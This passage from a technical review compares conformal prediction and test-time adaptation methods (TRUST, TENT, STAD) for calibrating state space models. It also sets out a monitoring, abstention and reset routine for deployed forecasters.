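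More elaborate methods don't always perform better. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight ways of making 90% intervals on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using a classical ARIMA forecaster and no neural networks. A simple split conformal method that computes a separate quantile for each horizon, from one to twelve months ahead, had the best combined score for width and misses. ARIMA's own normal intervals came second and ACI third. Three other conformal methods fell short of 90% coverage, including EnbPI, which had performed well under the simulated shift in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*.

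The best-performing method adapts somewhat, because it keeps adding recent errors to its calibration data. Monthly series are also short, so ACI has few outcomes to learn from, and Sabashvili used default settings throughout. For an SSM forecaster, rolling split conformal intervals with one quantile per horizon are a sensible baseline for ACI to beat.

### TRUST: adapting a vision SSM without labels

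These methods all need outcomes, whereas test-time adaptation changes the model's weights using unlabelled inputs. The best-known method, TENT, adjusts the normalisation layers to make the predictions more confident.

Dastani, Bahri and colleagues (2025) presented *TRUST*, an adaptation method designed for VMamba, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It rearranges the order of VMamba's four scans and works as follows:

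1. Before adaptation, rank the possible orders by the entropy of the model's predictions and keep the most confident ones, usually six.
2. For each order, classify a batch of images and treat the top class as if it were the true label.
3. Take one training step towards those labels, changing only the weights of the state space layers.
4. Average the weights from all the orders, and classify the batch again with the original order.

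A damaged patch enters the recurrence at a different point in each order, so averaging should cancel some of its effect on the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | No adaptation | TENT | TRUST | TRUST, reset after each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C (corrupted, 10 classes) | 65.9 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR100-C (corrupted, 100 classes) | 41.2 | 41.8 | 54.3 | 41.7 |
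| ImageNet-C (corrupted, 1,000 classes) | 38.7 | 41.7 | 56.1 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 31.4 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 31.3 | 31.9 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| PACS | 66.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 71.3 |

The gains are large, but the last column shows that, except on PACS, nearly all of them build up over many batches of the same kind of image. On ImageNet-C, a version with a single scan order already reached 53.4%, so rearranging the scans is not the main source of the gain there. The choice of orders still matters, and using the least confident ones cut accuracy on CIFAR10-C to 53.4%, 12.5 points below the accuracy without adaptation.

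Dastani and colleagues report accuracy and, in a further test, segmentation quality, but they do not report calibration. Their method, TRUST, uses the entropy of the predictions to choose scan orders, but they do not check on each dataset whether predictions with lower entropy are more often correct.

### Why self-training can raise confidence in errors

Suppose a two-class model assigns a 60% probability to a pump being healthy, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 between the classes. Each training step on the model's own answer raises this difference by the learning rate times one minus the current probability. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the score difference, the probability rises from 60% to 69%, then 75%, then 80%. The calculation does not use the pump's true condition, so the model becomes just as confident when the pump is faulty.

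If the model was right in 60 of 100 such cases, it was calibrated at first. After three steps it has the same 60 right answers but is 20 points overconfident. In a real network the images share weights, so updates from confident correct answers can also correct doubtful ones, which is presumably how TRUST gains accuracy. Calibration then depends on whether accuracy rises as fast as confidence.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, report that test-time adaptation often leaves a model's uncertainty poorly calibrated. Their method alters the style of each image, measures how often the prediction stays the same, and treats agreement as a sign that the prediction is correct. It lowered calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional corrections. Because it needs only forward passes and works with any adaptation method, running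 it on top of TRUST would be an obvious experiment.

### Tracking the classifier instead

*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) uses a state space model in the older, statistical sense. Its method, STAD, keeps the network's features fixed and adapts only the last layer, where each class has a weight vector that acts as its prototype. STAD treats these prototypes as hidden states that drift over time. With each unlabelled batch, it estimates which features belong to which class and moves each class's prototype towards its features. One version uses Kalman filters, which track the classifier across batches, whereas a Kalman layer tracks the contents of a single sequence.

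On satellite images of land use from later years, the unadapted network was 68.9% accurate. STAD left that unchanged when the classes arrived evenly mixed, but raised it to 86.3% when they arrived in long runs of one class. TENT's accuracy fell to 10.2% on those runs because it relies on statistics of the current batch. Removing STAD's model of drift lowered its accuracy on a set of school portraits from 85.5% to 61.0%. On artificially corrupted images, STAD reached 77.0% and TENT 87.6%, because changing the last layer, as STAD does, can't repair damaged features.

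These results are all accuracies from convolutional networks. In the version of STAD for large networks, confidence depends on how tightly the features cluster around the prototypes. A tight cluster around the wrong prototype would produce confident errors, much as self-training does. Schirmer and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the prototypes move closer together, and suggest that the distance between prototypes could serve as a warning sign when no labels are available.

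### A monitoring routine

No published study appears to have tested a complete monitoring routine on an SSM. The routine below is based on the evidence above and the failure modes from earlier sections, and its thresholds are starting points.

A useful log records, for each prediction, the probability or interval before and after any correction, the model version, the time since the last reading and the number of steps since the state was last empty. For a Mamba model, it also includes the size of the state and the averages of Δ, B and C in a few layers. Outcomes belong in the log as they arrive, including those for cases where the model raised no alarm. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) is an R package that updates conformal intervals as data arrive, keeps the ones already issued, and reports coverage, width and interval scores over time and by horizon.

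Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can hide a deteriorating model because it widens the intervals to bring coverage back to 90%. A dashboard that shows only the corrected coverage may therefore look normal for months. The change will show up in the interval width, the adjusted miscoverage level α_t and the coverage of the uncorrected interval.

A fall in rolling coverage can signal that a deployed model needs recalibration. With 200 independent outcomes and a true coverage of 90%, measured coverage falls below 84% less than 1% of the time, so 84% is a reasonable alarm threshold for a single check. Frequent checks or overlapping windows need a lower threshold to limit false alarms. *SteelAgent* notes that a fall in rolling coverage does not identify the type of shift, so recent results should then be split by gap length, position and sensor. If coverage is low in every group, the model needs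 new quantiles or a new temperature fitted to recent outcomes. If it is low only after long gaps, those cases need their own correction. A 90% split conformal interval needs at least nine outcomes to be finite, and far more to be stable.

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs observed outcomes to adjust its intervals, so when the outcome is readmission within 30 days, its adjustments lag by 30 days. In the meantime, changes in Δ, the state or the inputs can prompt someone to label a sample of recent cases. These changes should not trigger an automatic correction, because none of them shows whether confidence is too high or too low.

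**When to abstain.** The model should abstain and hand the case to a person when its interval is too wide to settle the decision, when an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the input, or when the time since the last reading is longer than any gap in the calibration tests. Abstaining changes the coverage of the remaining cases. If the widest fifth of the intervals cover 98% and the rest cover 88%, overall coverage is 90%, but abstaining on the widest fifth lowers it to 88%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to correct this by computing the quantile only from past cases that would have passed the same selection.

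The model should always start from an empty state for a new patient or machine. For a continuous stream, reasons to reset include a replaced sensor, a sequence longer than any the engineer has tested, and a state far larger than those seen in training. But a reset would erase the pump monitor's record of a pressure spike, just as an unfamiliar reading did. A safer procedure is to start a second copy of the model from an empty state, feed it as many recent readings as a training sequence contained, and compare the two copies' predictions before switching. If they disagree, the operator should check whether an important event happened before the earliest reading given to the second copy.

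Adapted weights also need a reset rule. An operator who uses TRUST should keep the original weights and run both versions on a small labelled sample at regular intervals. If the adapted version's confidence has risen by more than its accuracy, the original is safer, even if it makes somewhat more mistakes.
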